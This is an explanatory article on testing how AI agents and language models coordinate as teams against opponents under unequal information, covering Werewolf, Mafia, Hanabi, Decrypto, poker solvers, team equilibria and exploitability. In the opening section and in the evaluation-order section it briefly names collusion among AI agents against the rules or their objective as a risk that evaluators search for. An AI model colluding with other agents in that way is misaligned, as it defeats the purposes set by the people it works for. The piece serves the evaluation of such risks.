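# Testing how AI teams coordinate against opponents when information is unequal

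## What a contest between teams with unequal information tests

One way to test how well AI agents work together is to have them play as a team against an opponent, with some players knowing things that others do not. Researchers often use party games because the rules are short, every game has a winner, and the tester can control what each player knows. Interest in these tests is partly practical. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) lists miscoordination, conflict and collusion as the ways groups of AI systems can fail, and includes information asymmetries among the risk factors.

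Werewolf, also called Mafia, is a good first example. Under the rules on game designer Andrew Plotkin's page *A Mind Game*, nine people could play as follows. One is the moderator. The other eight each draw a card and keep it secret. Two are werewolves, five are ordinary villagers, and one is a villager with the powers of a seer. The game starts at night, when everyone closes their eyes. The moderator tells the werewolves to open theirs, and they see each other and silently point to a victim. After they close their eyes, the seer wakes and points to one player, and the moderator signals with a thumb whether that player is a werewolf. When day comes, the moderator names the victim, who reveals their card and may not speak again. The seven survivors talk, and may say anything, until a majority votes to execute someone. That player also reveals their card, and night falls again. The villagers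 win when both werewolves are dead. The werewolves win as soon as there are as many of them as villagers.

The villagers have little room for error. After the first night there are five of them, counting the seer if still alive, against two werewolves. If they execute one of their own on each of the first two days, and the werewolves kill another in the night between, two villagers face two werewolves and the werewolves win. Only the werewolves know who is on which side, so villagers have to vote together with teammates they cannot tell from werewolves, based on speeches that the werewolves also make. The seer knows a little more, but a seer who says so will probably die that night, and a werewolf can also claim to be the seer.

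### Teams, opponents and partners

A *team* is a set of players who receive the same payoff. *Team-maxmin equilibrium* (Basilico, Celli and colleagues, 2016) gives every team member the payoff U_T and the *opponent* −U_T, so the opponent gains exactly what the team loses. The opponent in that paper is a single player, whereas in Werewolf it is another team. Werewolf is a *hidden-role game*, in which players are secretly assigned to teams and at least some do not know who their teammates are. The werewolves are the *informed minority* and the villagers are the *uninformed majority*.

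*Information asymmetry* means any difference in what players know about the state of the game or each other's roles or messages. *Coordination* means choosing actions that work together, whether players agree on them beforehand, talk during play, or infer what the others will do.

Players who cannot talk freely tend to rely on conventions. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) adopts the philosopher David Lewis's definition of a convention as a self-sustaining regularity that solves a coordination problem where other solutions would have worked as well. Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which each player sees every hand but their own, offers many opportunities for conventions. Two agents may come to use the hint "blue" to mean "play your leftmost card", an example from *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023), but this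 convention helps only the two of them.

Evaluators therefore distinguish *self-play*, play among copies of one agent, from *cross-play*, play among agents built or trained separately. Scores can be much lower in cross-play. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that in three-player Hanabi, where a perfect score is 25, agents trained with a method called Other-Play averaged 23.98 in self-play and 17.36 with agents from other training runs of the same method.

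Language models usually play such games without having been trained on them, so self-play there means two or more instances of the same model playing together. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, gave them a very small game in which two players, Alice and Bob, share one score. Alice sees a cat or a dog. She can end the game for 1 point, give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal too, or signal without losing points by leaving a light on or off. Bob can then name the animal, for 10 points if he is right and −10 if he is wrong, or end the game for half a point. "On means cat" and "on means dog" are equally good codes. Either earns 10 points for a pair that shares it, but a pair with opposite codes loses 10 every time. Partners who have never met should therefore remove the wall and take a certain 5 points.

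The two seats differ, so the cross-play score of agents i and j averages both seatings:

XP(i, j) = ½ [J(i as Alice, j as Bob) + J(j as Alice, i as Bob)]

where J is the pair's expected score. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "on means cat" and could coordinate with itself. GPT-5.2, as Bob, called the opposite code natural. Scores between different models fell well below 5.

Copies of the same model do not always coordinate either. When Hayler and colleagues told the models that their partner was an identical instance, GPT-5.2 removed the wall in only about 5 percent of cases, down from about 75 percent. In the rest, it turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so Bob learned nothing from the light. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), copies of one model playing without messages mostly beat the Nash equilibrium score (the score when no player can gain by changing only their own action)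 in two-player games, but they were far less reliable in team games.

Cross-play does not always lower scores so much, either. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) has preliminary evidence from Hanabi that teams mixing Grok 3 Mini and o4-mini score somewhere between the averages each model gets when playing with itself, which are 14.9 for Grok 3 Mini and 11.3 for o4-mini. This evidence covers only one pair of models. Models that play from the written rules may have fewer private codes to disagree about, but the result does not establish this.

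### Four kinds of information gap

Teammates may hold different facts. *TeamGym* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) took decisions from legal, financial, medical and software documents and identified a minimal set of facts sufficient to settle each one. It gave all of these facts to one model, or one fact to each member of a team whose members could exchange messages. Across eight models, splitting the facts lowered the success rate by 22.9 percentage points. The rate fell by another 19.9 points when members first had to find their fact in the source documents, which looks more like a reading problem than a teamwork problem. TeamGym has no opponent, so the 22.9-point drop reflects the difficulty of pooling facts among players who have no reason to hide anything.

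Opponents may overhear the team's messages. *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (Lupu, Willi and Foerster, 2025) adapts the word game Decrypto for language models. Alice and Bob share four secret keywords, numbered one to four. Each turn, Alice draws a code of three digits, such as 2-3-4, and gives a public hint for the keyword each digit refers to. Bob tries to recover the code, and so does Eve, who hears the hints but does not have the keywords. Eve wins if Bob guesses wrong twice or she guesses right twice. Alice and Bob win if neither happens within eight turns.

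Players may not know who their teammates are, like the villagers in Werewolf and most of the loyal players in Avalon, a related game.

Finally, one side may observe more of the other's actions. This also happens in Werewolf, where the werewolves see every accusation and vote the villagers make, but the villagers have their eyes shut while the werewolves pick a victim and see only the result. An evaluator could create the same gap in almost any game by giving one side a log of the other's past play. The gap should matter most when that side has time to study the log.

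A single game can contain several of these gaps, so an evaluator cannot tell from a poor result in Werewolf alone which of them caused it. To find out, the evaluator has to add or remove one gap at a time.

### What an opponent changes

In a purely cooperative game, any convention works if both partners share it. An opponent limits the choice, because the hint that is clearest to Bob is often clearest to Eve, and a hint obscure enough to confuse Eve may also confuse Bob. The problem grows during the game because all three players see the true code at the end of every turn, so Eve can learn from the same consistent hints that help Bob. Lupu and colleagues give the example of a digit for which Alice has already offered "lightning" and "Zeus". Even if Eve doesn't know that the keyword is "thunder", she can guess that the next word about storms or electricity belongs to the same digit.

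Opponents can exploit predictable play even when nobody sends a signal. Suppose the villagers agree to execute whoever makes the first accusation each day. This puts all their votes on one player, but werewolves who notice the rule will wait for a villager to speak first. The usual remedy in game theory is to randomize, but teammates who randomize separately stop matching each other. Game theorists calculate team equilibria to find the best compromise between unpredictability and coordination.

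Hayler and colleagues chose minimal cooperative games because complicated ones make it hard to locate a coordination failure. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the reason a model fails to cooperate is unclear in competitive games, unlike in purely cooperative ones. That seems a good argument for running a cooperative version first, but a weaker one for stopping there, because a team can get a perfect score without an opponent even if an opponent could read its signals or exploit its habits.

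### Four causes of a loss

A team can lose because its members play poorly as individuals. For example, a villager who forgets yesterday's vote would do badly on any team, and a single-player memory test would reveal the problem.

A team can also lose because capable players coordinate poorly. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) tests models in ALEM, a survival world where agents gather materials, build and fight monsters. It scores ordinary progress separately from tasks that need several agents, such as striking one target at the same moment or finishing a teammate's task within a short window. On the hardest setting, GPT-5.4 earned 11.8 percent of the available reward for ordinary progress, second among 13 models, but only 4.2 percent of the reward for coordination. Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 13.8 and 17.5 percent.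 The total scores, 8.6 percent for GPT-5.4 and 15.4 percent for Gemini, don't show that the gap was mostly in coordination. Counting friendly acts would have made GPT-5.4 look like a strong coordinator, because it traded with its teammates more than any other model did.

A team can lose simply because its opponent is stronger. Lupu and colleagues found win rates in Decrypto uninformative because the models they tested were much better at intercepting hints than at giving them, so Eve won more often in most match-ups. They instead count miscommunications and interceptions separately, and also report how many turns the pair survives. A miscommunication is a failure between Alice and Bob. An interception is harder to interpret, because the hint may have been too obvious or Eve may have been unusually good. Keeping the same Eve while changing Alice and Bob at least makes the pairs comparable,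 and the benchmark has a setting for this.

The fourth cause is an unfavorable role. In Plotkin's simulations of Werewolf, the villagers had significantly worse chances when the number of people, moderator included, was even. In a simplified version, with no seer and each day's victim drawn at random, six villagers against two werewolves win about 23 percent of games, but seven villagers win only about 16 percent. *A Mind Game* offers the likely reason, which is that an even game always ends with a killing at night, and an extra killing always favors the werewolves. A village that wins 30 percent of the eight-player games has therefore done better than chance, while a werewolf pair that wins 70 percent has done worse. A single win rate that pools the two roles partly measures which role an agent was dealt. Evaluators can avoid this by rotating the roles and calculating a separate win rate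 for each, called a *role-conditioned win rate*.

### From Mafia to language models

Dimitry Davidoff invented Mafia in 1986, while he was a psychology student at Moscow State University and teaching high-school students. He had been sending a couple of them into the hall to agree on a secret topic for the rest of the class to guess, and he realized that *who* was in the agreement was the bigger secret. His original rules had no moderator and no seer, and the killers could not communicate at night. Plotkin learned the game in 1997 and changed the gangsters to werewolves. The mathematics has a separate origin in the theory of teams, people who share an objective but not their information, which Park and colleagues trace to work by Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner in the 1960s and 1970s. In 1997, von Stengel and Koller's *Team-Maxmin Equilibria* modeled a team with identical payoffs playing against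 a single adversary. *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (2023) dates the algorithmic study of team games back at least to that article. In 2016, Basilico and colleagues still knew of only two computational works on the team-maxmin equilibrium.

Reinforcement learning, in which agents improve by trial and error, then produced teams for video games. OpenAI Five, a team of five agents that learned mainly by self-play, beat the world champions at Dota 2 in 2019. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) used cross-play to test whether agents could also work with partners they had not trained with. *Beyond Static Evaluation* (2026) describes a team of entrants in a three-a-side maritime capture-the-flag competition who could not get their trained policies to beat handwritten rules, and used a language model to improve the rules instead. By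 then, language models had also become players themselves. Hao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, mention Cicero, a 2022 agent for the negotiation game Diplomacy, and two later collections of competitive games, GTBench and GameBench. They also point out that these players differ from others because their moves are utterances, which are not chosen from a fixed list. A reinforcement-learning agent in Hanabi chooses among a few legal hints, whereas Alice in Decrypto can allude to anything she expects Bob to recognize.

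### The order of work

An evaluator should begin by specifying the contest: the teams, the payoffs, what each player knows at the start, and what each sees and hears during play. Before any agent plays, the evaluator should also establish what results random play and the best possible play would give. Without these reference values, nobody can say whether a village that wins 23 percent of its games has failed. The evaluator then runs the contest and afterwards changes the team's size, communication links or members, one at a time. Those runs provide examples of permitted teamwork, which make it easier to search next for *collusion*, coordination by some of the agents for their own benefit and against the rules or the objective they received. The evaluator then tests the team against different opponents, including some that have studied it. The last step is to check whether the score came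 from coordination or only from the strength of the individual players, the choice of opponent and the deal of the cards.

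## Calculating a team's best result when teammates know each other

A Werewolf village that wins 40 percent of its games may have done better than random voting and still have played badly. To judge how well it played, an evaluator needs to know the best result a team in its position could guarantee. This result is easiest to calculate when all the players know who is on which team, as in Decrypto, or in poker when two players work together against a third. The teammates can then agree on a plan, which villagers cannot do when they don't know who is on their side.

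A team's guaranteed result is what it gets against an opponent that knows its strategy and plays a *best response*, the strategy that does best against the team's. The reference value is the highest result that the team can guarantee against any opponent. An evaluator may observe win rates far above this value when the opponent is weak.

### Why a Nash equilibrium is a poor reference

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone. This condition is too weak for a team, because teammates might still gain by changing together. For example, in one matching game, two teammates and an opponent each secretly choose 0 or 1, and the team wins only if all three choices are the same. Suppose both teammates always choose 0 and the opponent always chooses 1. The opponent wins every game and has no reason to change. A teammate who switches to 1 alone still loses, because the two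 teammates no longer match. This is a Nash equilibrium, even though the teammates would win every game against this opponent if they both switched to 1.

Basilico and colleagues proved that a team's worst Nash equilibrium can be worse than its best by an arbitrarily large factor, even with two teammates, two actions each and payoffs of only 0 and 1. An evaluator who happened to calculate the bad equilibrium of the matching game would consider a team successful if it won one game in a hundred. In *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation*, Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by treating the team as a single player, so a joint change of plan counts as one player's deviation.

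### What the teammates may share

How well the best joint plan does depends on what the teammates can share. If they share nothing once they have chosen their strategies, the optimum is the *team-maxmin equilibrium*. They may agree beforehand that each will choose 0 with a certain probability, but each then makes the random draw privately. For teammates with strategies s₁ and s₂ and an opponent with strategy t, the team's value is

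v_No = max over s₁, s₂ of min over t of U(s₁, s₂, t)

where U is the team's expected payoff.

In the matching game, let p and q be the probabilities with which the two teammates choose 0. The team wins with probability pq if the opponent chooses 0 and with probability (1 − p)(1 − q) if the opponent chooses 1. The opponent picks whichever is smaller, so

v_No = max over p, q of min( pq, (1 − p)(1 − q) ) = 1/4

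The product of the two terms is p(1 − p) times q(1 − q). Neither factor can exceed 1/4, so the product is at most 1/16 and the smaller of the two terms is at most 1/4. The teammates reach this limit by each flipping a fair coin, so the answer is 1/4.

In a *correlated team-maxmin equilibrium* (TMECor), the teammates randomly draw a joint plan before play, without the opponent seeing it. Here they need only one shared coin flip, with both choosing 0 on heads and 1 on tails. They always match each other and the opponent can only guess their choice, so the team wins half its games. No plan can guarantee more, because any pair of choices wins at most half the time against an opponent who flips a fair coin. The correlated value, v_Cor, is therefore 1/2.

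The teammates may also be able to send each other private messages during the game. Celli and Gatti (2018) model this with a mediator in *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games*. Each teammate tells the mediator what they have observed, and the mediator recommends an action to each. In the matching game, messages don't improve on the shared coin because neither teammate learns anything worth reporting.

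Messages matter when one teammate knows something that the other needs. Suppose only one teammate sees the result of a fair coin flip, and the other must guess it. Without a message, the guesser will be right half the time whatever they agree beforehand, because even a shared random plan contains no information about this flip. One private message raises the success rate from 1/2 to 1. In Celli and Gatti's version, an opponent chooses the side of the coin, and a teammate they call a spy only observes and reports the choice. The opponent does best to choose each side equally often, so the numbers are the same. A team can always ignore a shared random plan or a message, so in general v_Com ≥ v_Cor ≥ v_No, where v_Com is the value with private messages.

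In many games for language models, including Decrypto, teammates can send messages that the opponent also hears. Carminati and colleagues give a minimal example. One teammate sees a random bit and publicly announces one bit. The second teammate and the opponent then each guess the original bit, and the team wins only if the second teammate is right and the opponent is wrong. Without a shared coin, the opponent learns everything the second teammate learns from the announcement, and the team can guarantee only a 1/4 chance of winning. If the teammates secretly share a coin flip, they can agree that the announcement will be true on heads and false on tails. The second teammate then always guesses correctly, the opponent learns nothing, and the team wins half the time. The flip works as an encryption key, and it would stop being safe if the team reused it, because an opponent who saw the true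 bit after one round could decode the next announcement.

For language models, the software that runs the test determines which value applies. Two instances that receive the same strategy notes but no common random number can guarantee at most v_No. If the evaluator writes the same secret random number into both prompts, they can reach v_Cor. If they have a private channel, v_Com is the right reference. A pair that wins 25 percent of its matching games against a best-responding opponent has therefore played perfectly if it had no shared random number, but has won only half as often as it could have if it had one.

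### How much a missing link can cost

Basilico and colleagues call the ratio v_Cor / v_No the *price of uncorrelation*, with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1. They proved that in games where everyone moves at once, it never exceeds m^(n−2), where m is the number of actions per player and n is the number of players, counting the opponent. The matching game has m = 2 and n = 3, so the limit is 2, and the game reaches it. With three teammates the ratio rises to 4, because they win one game in eight when they play independently but still win half when they share a coin flip.

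Their proof shows how to turn the best correlated plan into independent play. One teammate chooses each action with the same overall probability as in that plan, and the other n − 2 teammates each choose evenly among the actions the plan ever gives them. Each of those n − 2 teammates has at most m actions, so each action the plan gives them is chosen with probability at least 1/m. Every joint action in the original plan therefore still occurs at least 1/m^(n−2) times as often as before. Because no payoff is negative, the team keeps at least that fraction of the correlated value.

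In games with several moves, the losses can be larger. Celli and Gatti measure a game's size by L, its number of possible endings. They constructed games in which a shared plan is worth L/4 times as much as independent play, and others in which private messages are worth L/2 times as much as independent play. Messages can also be worth √L times as much as a shared plan.

These are extreme cases, and Celli and Gatti found much smaller losses in randomly generated games. For three players and 2,048 endings, the worst-case ratio between a team's results with messages and with a shared plan is above 45, but the average in their random games was below 2. This average probably does not apply to games like Decrypto, which are designed around passing on information, because random payoffs do not particularly reward a team for doing that.

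### Why the optimum is hard to calculate

A team's best result is easiest to calculate when teammates can report everything they see. They then amount to one player with a perfect memory, and standard linear programming finds v_Com in time that grows polynomially with the size of the game. If teammates can only share a plan, finding a correlated equilibrium is NP-hard even for two teammates against one opponent. No known algorithm handles every case of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. For teammates who share nothing, even a close approximation of the value is hard to find, and the exact solution may require irrational probabilities. In Celli and Gatti's experiments, an hour was enough to solve games with more than 16,000 endings when teammates could send messages and more than 2,000 when they could only share a plan. The program for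 independent play scaled poorly, and its running time varied greatly from game to game.

Independent play complicates the calculation because averaging two strategies the team is allowed to use can produce one it is not. Teammates can play "both choose 0" or "both choose 1" without a shared coin, but mixing the two half and half requires one. It also matters which side commits to a strategy first. In the matching game, an independent team can guarantee only 1/4 if it commits first, but at least 1/2 if the opponent does. In ordinary two-player zero-sum games these two values are equal, and fast solvers depend on that.

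Carminati and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions, the calculation is even harder when both sides are teams. An evaluator who cannot find v_Cor can still set limits on it. The value with private messages is an upper limit. For a lower limit, the evaluator can choose any team strategy and calculate a single opponent's best response to it, which is also quick. The upper limit would be of little use in Decrypto, because a private channel removes the game's whole difficulty.

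### Solving the game through a coordinator

Carminati and colleagues' method is easiest to follow in Kuhn poker, a tiny benchmark game. In the three-player version, each player puts one chip in the pot and receives one card from a deck with one card of each rank. Players take turns to check or bet one more chip. Once someone bets, the others must call or fold, and the highest remaining card wins the pot. Suppose the deck has four cards and two of the players are a team.

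The first step is to replace the teammates with an imaginary coordinator who plays for both. This coordinator has *imperfect recall*, meaning they know the first teammate's card when acting for that teammate but must forget it when acting for the second. Standard solvers for two-player games are designed for players who never forget, so they do not apply directly.

The second step removes the forgetting by showing the coordinator only the public bets and never any cards. At the start, the teammates could hold any of 4 × 3 = 12 ordered pairs of cards. This set of possibilities is the coordinator's *belief*.

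The coordinator does not know which card the acting teammate holds, so they give an instruction for every card the teammate might have. Carminati and colleagues call this set of instructions a *prescription*, such as "bet with a 3 or a 4, check with a 1 or a 2". With two actions and four cards, there are 2⁴ = 16 possible prescriptions. The teammate looks at their card and follows the instruction for it.

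The coordinator then watches what the teammate does. If the teammate bets, their card must be the 3 or the 4, and the belief shrinks from twelve pairs to six. The second teammate can draw the same conclusion because they know the plan, so an ordinary bet can also carry information between the partners. The coordinator bases the next prescription on the smaller belief, and this continues until the hand ends.

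This leaves a two-player game in which neither side forgets anything, and standard methods can solve it. Carminati and colleagues use counterfactual regret minimization, an algorithm that plays the game against itself many times. At each decision point, it records each action's regret, which is how much more that action would have scored than the current strategy, and shifts probability toward actions with positive regret. The two sides' average strategies approach an equilibrium.

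Real teammates do not need a coordinator during the game. Before it starts, they jointly draw one complete plan at random from the solution, and each then privately works out what the coordinator would prescribe.

The transformed game can be enormous. With eight ranks, Kuhn poker has 8,401 positions and the coordinator's version has about 618 million. But many sequences of prescriptions lead to the same belief, and the decisions from that point on are identical. Carminati and colleagues merge these sequences and represent the team's options with about 1.8 million points. This representation has size at most |H|(b + 1)^(k+1), where |H| is the number of positions in the original game, b is the largest number of actions at any decision, and k is the number of private situations the teammates might be in, given what they know in common. In four-rank Kuhn poker, k is 8 because each of the two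 teammates has four possible cards. It would be 1 if teammates always knew the same things.

An older approach, column generation, builds up a short list of joint plans. The algorithm finds the equilibrium using only the plans on the list, calculates the team's best reply to the opponent's strategy in that equilibrium, and adds that reply to the list. It stops when the best reply is already on the list. Celli and Gatti showed that the list can in principle stay short, because some optimal strategy uses no more joint plans than the opponent has sequences of moves. The hardest step is finding the team's best reply, which is itself NP-hard.

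### Two poker players against a third

In *Ex ante coordination and collusion in zero-sum multi-player extensive-form games* (2018), Farina, Celli and colleagues calculated what two poker players could win as a team by agreeing on a joint strategy beforehand, which the rules of poker forbid. In their algorithm, the team and the opponent take turns playing a best response to the other side's average strategy so far.

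The team's best result depended on when the opponent acted. In four-rank Kuhn poker, the team gained about 0.041 chips per hand when the opponent acted first and 0.026 when the opponent acted second, but it lost 0.045 when the opponent acted last, so even a team that plays perfectly can lose chips in that last arrangement. Three equally skilled players without a team would each average zero if they rotated through the seats, so the team's average over the three arrangements measures the benefit of teaming up. This average is about 0.007 chips per hand with four ranks and 0.021 with seven.

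Farina and colleagues also found that coordinated teams earned substantially more than teammates who randomized separately. In the seven-rank game with the opponent in the second seat, the coordinated team earned 0.033 chips per hand in a longer run of the solver, compared with 0.020 for the best independent play found. The search for the best independent play ran out of time, so the true difference may be smaller.

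These solutions were fairly rough. In the seven-rank game, the 2018 algorithm took 24 minutes to bring its error within 0.5 percent of the payoff range. That range is 6 chips, so the error could be as large as 0.03 chips, about as much as the team stood to gain. The games also included Leduc poker, which adds a second round of betting and a shared card that players can pair with their own. With three ranks, the algorithm took an hour and a half to bring its error within 1 percent of a 21-chip range, and column generation ran out of memory.

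Later solvers are much faster. *Faster Algorithms for Optimal Ex-Ante Coordinated Collusive Strategies in Extensive-Form Zero-Sum Games* (Farina, Celli and colleagues, 2020) reports a speedup of three orders of magnitude on games that the previous best method could solve. Carminati and colleagues compared their coordinator method with an improved form of column generation. The table gives some of their results for two players against an opponent in the third seat. The times include set-up, and both methods solved to the tighter of the two tolerances tried.

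| Game | Positions | k | Team's value | Coordinator method | Column generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn, 4 ranks | 601 | 8 | −0.042 | 0.01 s | 0.02 s |
| Kuhn, 8 ranks | 8,401 | 16 | −0.019 | 1 min 38 s | 0.3 s |
| Kuhn, 12 ranks | 33,001 | 24 | −0.014 | out of memory | 1.4 s |
| Leduc, 3 ranks, 3 suits, 1 bet per round | 12,688 | 6 | 0.215 | 0.5 s | 46 s |
| Leduc, 2 ranks, 3 suits, 5 bets per round | 1,299,005 | 4 | 0.953 | 43 s | over 6 hours |

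The number of positions in a game does not reliably predict whether the coordinator method can solve it. The method solved a Leduc game with 1.3 million positions in under a minute but failed on a Kuhn game about one fortieth that size, because twelve possible cards give the teammates far more possibilities to consider than two ranks do. An evaluator who wants a test with a known optimum should therefore limit what teammates can privately know, which matters more than limiting the game's length.

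The coordinator method also works for larger teams and for games between two teams. In a six-player version of Liar's Dice, a bluffing game about hidden dice, the team's value was 0.072 with three players on each side, 0.265 with four against two, and 0.333 with five against one. The increase cannot be attributed to better coordination alone, because each added teammate also meant one fewer opponent.

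### Exploitability

Once the optimum is known, an evaluator can measure how far a particular strategy falls short of it. The *exploitability* of a team strategy x is

exploitability(x) = v − min over t of U(x, t)

where v is the team's equilibrium value and the second term is what x earns against a best response. An optimal strategy has an exploitability of zero. The same definition works for the opponent with the signs reversed, and solvers commonly track the sum of the two as a measure of how close they are to an equilibrium.

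In the matching game, a team's win rate can look good even when the team is exploitable. Suppose that, over many recorded games, two agents without a shared coin both choose 0 in 49 percent and both choose 1 in 9 percent, as they would if each independently chose 0 with probability 0.7. They win 29 percent of the time against an opponent who flips a fair coin, which looks better than the 25 percent that perfect independent play guarantees. But an opponent who always chooses 1 holds them to 9 percent, so their exploitability is 0.16. If they had a shared coin and played the same way, it would be 0.41, because they could have guaranteed 50 percent.

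In a larger example from the 2018 poker results, Farina and colleagues computed a team strategy for three-rank Leduc with the opponent in the third seat. After 1,000 rounds, the strategy earned about 0.15 chips per hand against the opponent strategy from the same run, but lost 0.04 against a best response. If this is the game for which Carminati and colleagues later found a value of 0.215, as its size suggests, the strategy's exploitability was about 0.26 chips. An evaluator who tested the team only against the opponent strategy from the same run would have seen it make a profit.

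These calculations require the probability of every action in every situation. An evaluator can estimate these probabilities for a language model in a small game by repeating the game many times, but can't do so for a long conversation. The usual substitute is to train an opponent against the team. If the opponent wins consistently, the team is exploitable, but if it fails, that proves much less, since a better opponent might have succeeded.

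### What the values leave out

A solver needs a complete list of possible actions and a description of which situations each player can tell apart. Poker can be specified this way, but Decrypto can't because its hints are open-ended. An evaluator could make Decrypto solvable by replacing the words with meaningless symbols, but the solution would then be a secret codebook, and the game would no longer test how well Alice can predict what Bob and Eve will understand, which is what it is supposed to measure.

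The values are also calculated as if computation were unlimited, so that the team can follow a plan covering every situation with exact probabilities and the opponent always finds the best response. A real team may be unable to carry out the optimal plan. A real opponent may also make mistakes that a different strategy would exploit more, so the team with the lowest exploitability will not necessarily win the most games in a tournament.

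Even the team-maxmin equilibrium, in which teammates share nothing during play, assumes that they chose their strategies together. Two agents meeting for the first time have not done so, and giving them a shared coin can worsen their results. In the matching game, if one agent takes heads to mean 0 and the other takes it to mean 1, they will never match and will lose every game, whereas two agents flipping separate coins would still win a quarter of their games. An evaluator who puts the same random bit in both prompts should check that the agents interpret it the same way before attributing their losses to the opponent.

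## Calculating a team's best result when teammates are hidden from each other

Villagers in Mafia cannot agree on a secret plan before the game because they don't know who the other villagers are. They can plan aloud once play begins, but the mafiosi hear the plan and can pretend to follow it. The best result the villagers can guarantee depends on what messages the players can send and whether any villager has reliable information about another. In the simplest version of Mafia, calculating that result takes only a few lines of arithmetic.

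### Random elimination in Mafia

Suppose two of six players are mafiosi, nobody has a special role, and the game starts with a killing at night. Three villagers and two mafiosi are alive on the first morning, and the village eliminates one of the five at random. With probability 3/5 it eliminates a villager, and the mafiosi win because they now equal the villagers in number. With probability 2/5 it eliminates a mafioso. The other mafioso then kills a villager, leaving two villagers and one mafioso. The next day, the village has a 1/3 chance of eliminating the mafioso and loses if it picks wrongly. The village therefore wins with probability 2/5 × 1/3 = 2/15, or about 13 percent.

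Migdał (2010), in *A mathematical model of the Mafia game*, gives a formula for games of any size. If n players are alive at the start of a day and m of them are mafiosi, the mafia's chance of winning is

w(n, m) = ((n − m)/n) · w(n − 2, m) + (m/n) · w(n − 2, m − 1)

with w = 0 when no mafiosi are left and w = 1 when they are in the majority. The first term covers the days when the village eliminates one of its own, and the second covers the days when it finds a mafioso. For seven players including two mafiosi, the formula gives the village 8/35, or 23 percent, which agrees with Plotkin's simulation of the eight-player game after its first night.

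The formula also reproduces the odd-even effect that Plotkin found. When the game starts by day, a lone mafioso among four players wins 37.5 percent of the time, and Migdał points out that adding five more villagers raises the mafioso's chance to 40.6 percent. An evaluator testing whether larger villages coordinate better should therefore add villagers in pairs.

*Mafia* (Braverman, Etesami and Mossel, 2008) proves that when there are no special roles, no village strategy guarantees a better result than eliminating players at random. To enforce random elimination, each of the n players announces a whole number from 0 to n − 1 at the same moment, and the remainder when the sum is divided by n determines who is eliminated. One number chosen honestly at random is enough to make every remainder equally likely, and the villagers have enough votes to carry out the result. The mafiosi can prevent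 the village from doing any better by behaving exactly as villagers would until they are in the majority, because the village then cannot tell them apart and finds mafiosi only as often as chance allows.

So the highest chance of winning that the six-player village can guarantee is 2/15. It may well win more often in practice, since real mafiosi contradict themselves or defend each other too eagerly. The procedure depends on all players announcing their numbers at once. If language models speak in turn, a mafioso who speaks last can choose the number that kills a villager, so the test software should collect all the numbers before showing any of them.

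### How large the minority can be

Braverman and colleagues also found that, without special roles, both sides have a reasonable chance of winning when the number of mafiosi is on the order of √R, where R is the total number of players. In their simulations, the mafia won half the time when it had about 0.643√R members, or about 64 in a game of 10,000 players.

So few mafiosi are enough because their share of the population grows as the game goes on. With M mafiosi alive among R players, the quantity M(M − 1)/R stays the same on average from one day to the next. In a game that starts with 100 mafiosi among 10,000 players, this value is close to 1. It is likely to still be near 1 when 100 players remain, which means about ten of them will be mafiosi. The mafia's share will have risen from 1 percent to about 10 percent, and it continues to rise. A later paper, *A Theoretical Study of Mafia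 Games* (2008), objects that the main theorem cannot hold under the conditions Braverman and colleagues stated, but confirms their conclusion using a recursive formula.

Adding a single detective, who has the same power as the seer in Werewolf, changes the result. The mafia then needs to be a fixed fraction of the population to have a reasonable chance of winning, however large the population is.

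In Braverman and colleagues' strategy, the detective collects the names of villagers. Finding mafiosi would not be enough, because the detective is unlikely to live long enough to identify more than about half of them, and in a large game the other half could still win. After investigating people at random for a while, the detective privately sends the list of villagers to everyone on it and asks to be executed by the village. The execution confirms the detective's role, so the people on the list know they can trust it. They can then secretly agree on whom to eliminate by day, much as the mafiosi do at night.

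The proof for one detective covers mafias of up to one forty-ninth of a very large population. In a version without private messages, the detective waits until they have cleared more than half of the surviving players, then publishes the list. This is riskier because the detective has to survive much longer, and the proof guarantees only a 1 in 108 chance of success. None of these results gives a reference value for an eight-player game with a seer, but they do suggest that scoring a seer only by how many werewolves it exposes may miss its most useful contribution, which is telling villagers whom they can trust.

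### The hidden-role equilibrium

*Hidden-Role Games* (Carminati, Zhang et al., 2023) gave the first general definition of optimal play for games like Mafia and Avalon, called a *hidden-role equilibrium*. In this equilibrium, the uninformed majority plays the joint strategy that gives it the highest expected payoff when the informed minority knows that strategy and plays a best response. That payoff is the value of the game.

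The definition does not let the majority draw a shared random plan in secret beforehand, as teammates do in a correlated team-maxmin equilibrium. Players have no teammates until the roles are dealt, and even then nobody in the majority knows who their teammates are.

Even a small shared secret can ruin a hidden-role game. In an example from Carminati and colleagues, three players draw two loyal cards and one traitor card. They talk and then elect one player by majority vote, and the loyal players win if that player is loyal. If the traitor talks exactly as a loyal player would, the loyal players can do no better than elect someone at random, so they win 2/3 of the time. Now suppose one loyal card is marked A and the other B. The loyal players can then win every game by having each player announce a letter. If the traitor claims A, two players have claimed it, so the player who claimed B must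 be loyal. The same reasoning works if the traitor claims B, and a traitor who claims neither is exposed at once.

This could easily happen by accident in a test of language models. If the prompts call the villagers "villager 1", "villager 2" and so on, the labels have the same effect as the letters on the cards. The secret random number that helps two known teammates in the matching game would be even worse here, because villagers could use it as a password. All players with the same role should therefore receive identical descriptions of it.

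To calculate the value, Carminati and colleagues split each player into two selves. One self decides what the player does when dealt a majority role, and the other decides what the player does when dealt a minority role. The other players see which player acted but not which self was in control. A five-player game becomes a game among ten selves whose teams never change, so it is possible to apply the team-maxmin equilibrium, in which teammates choose their strategies together but make their random draws separately. The value is

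v = max over x₁, …, xₙ of min over y of U(x₁, …, xₙ, y)

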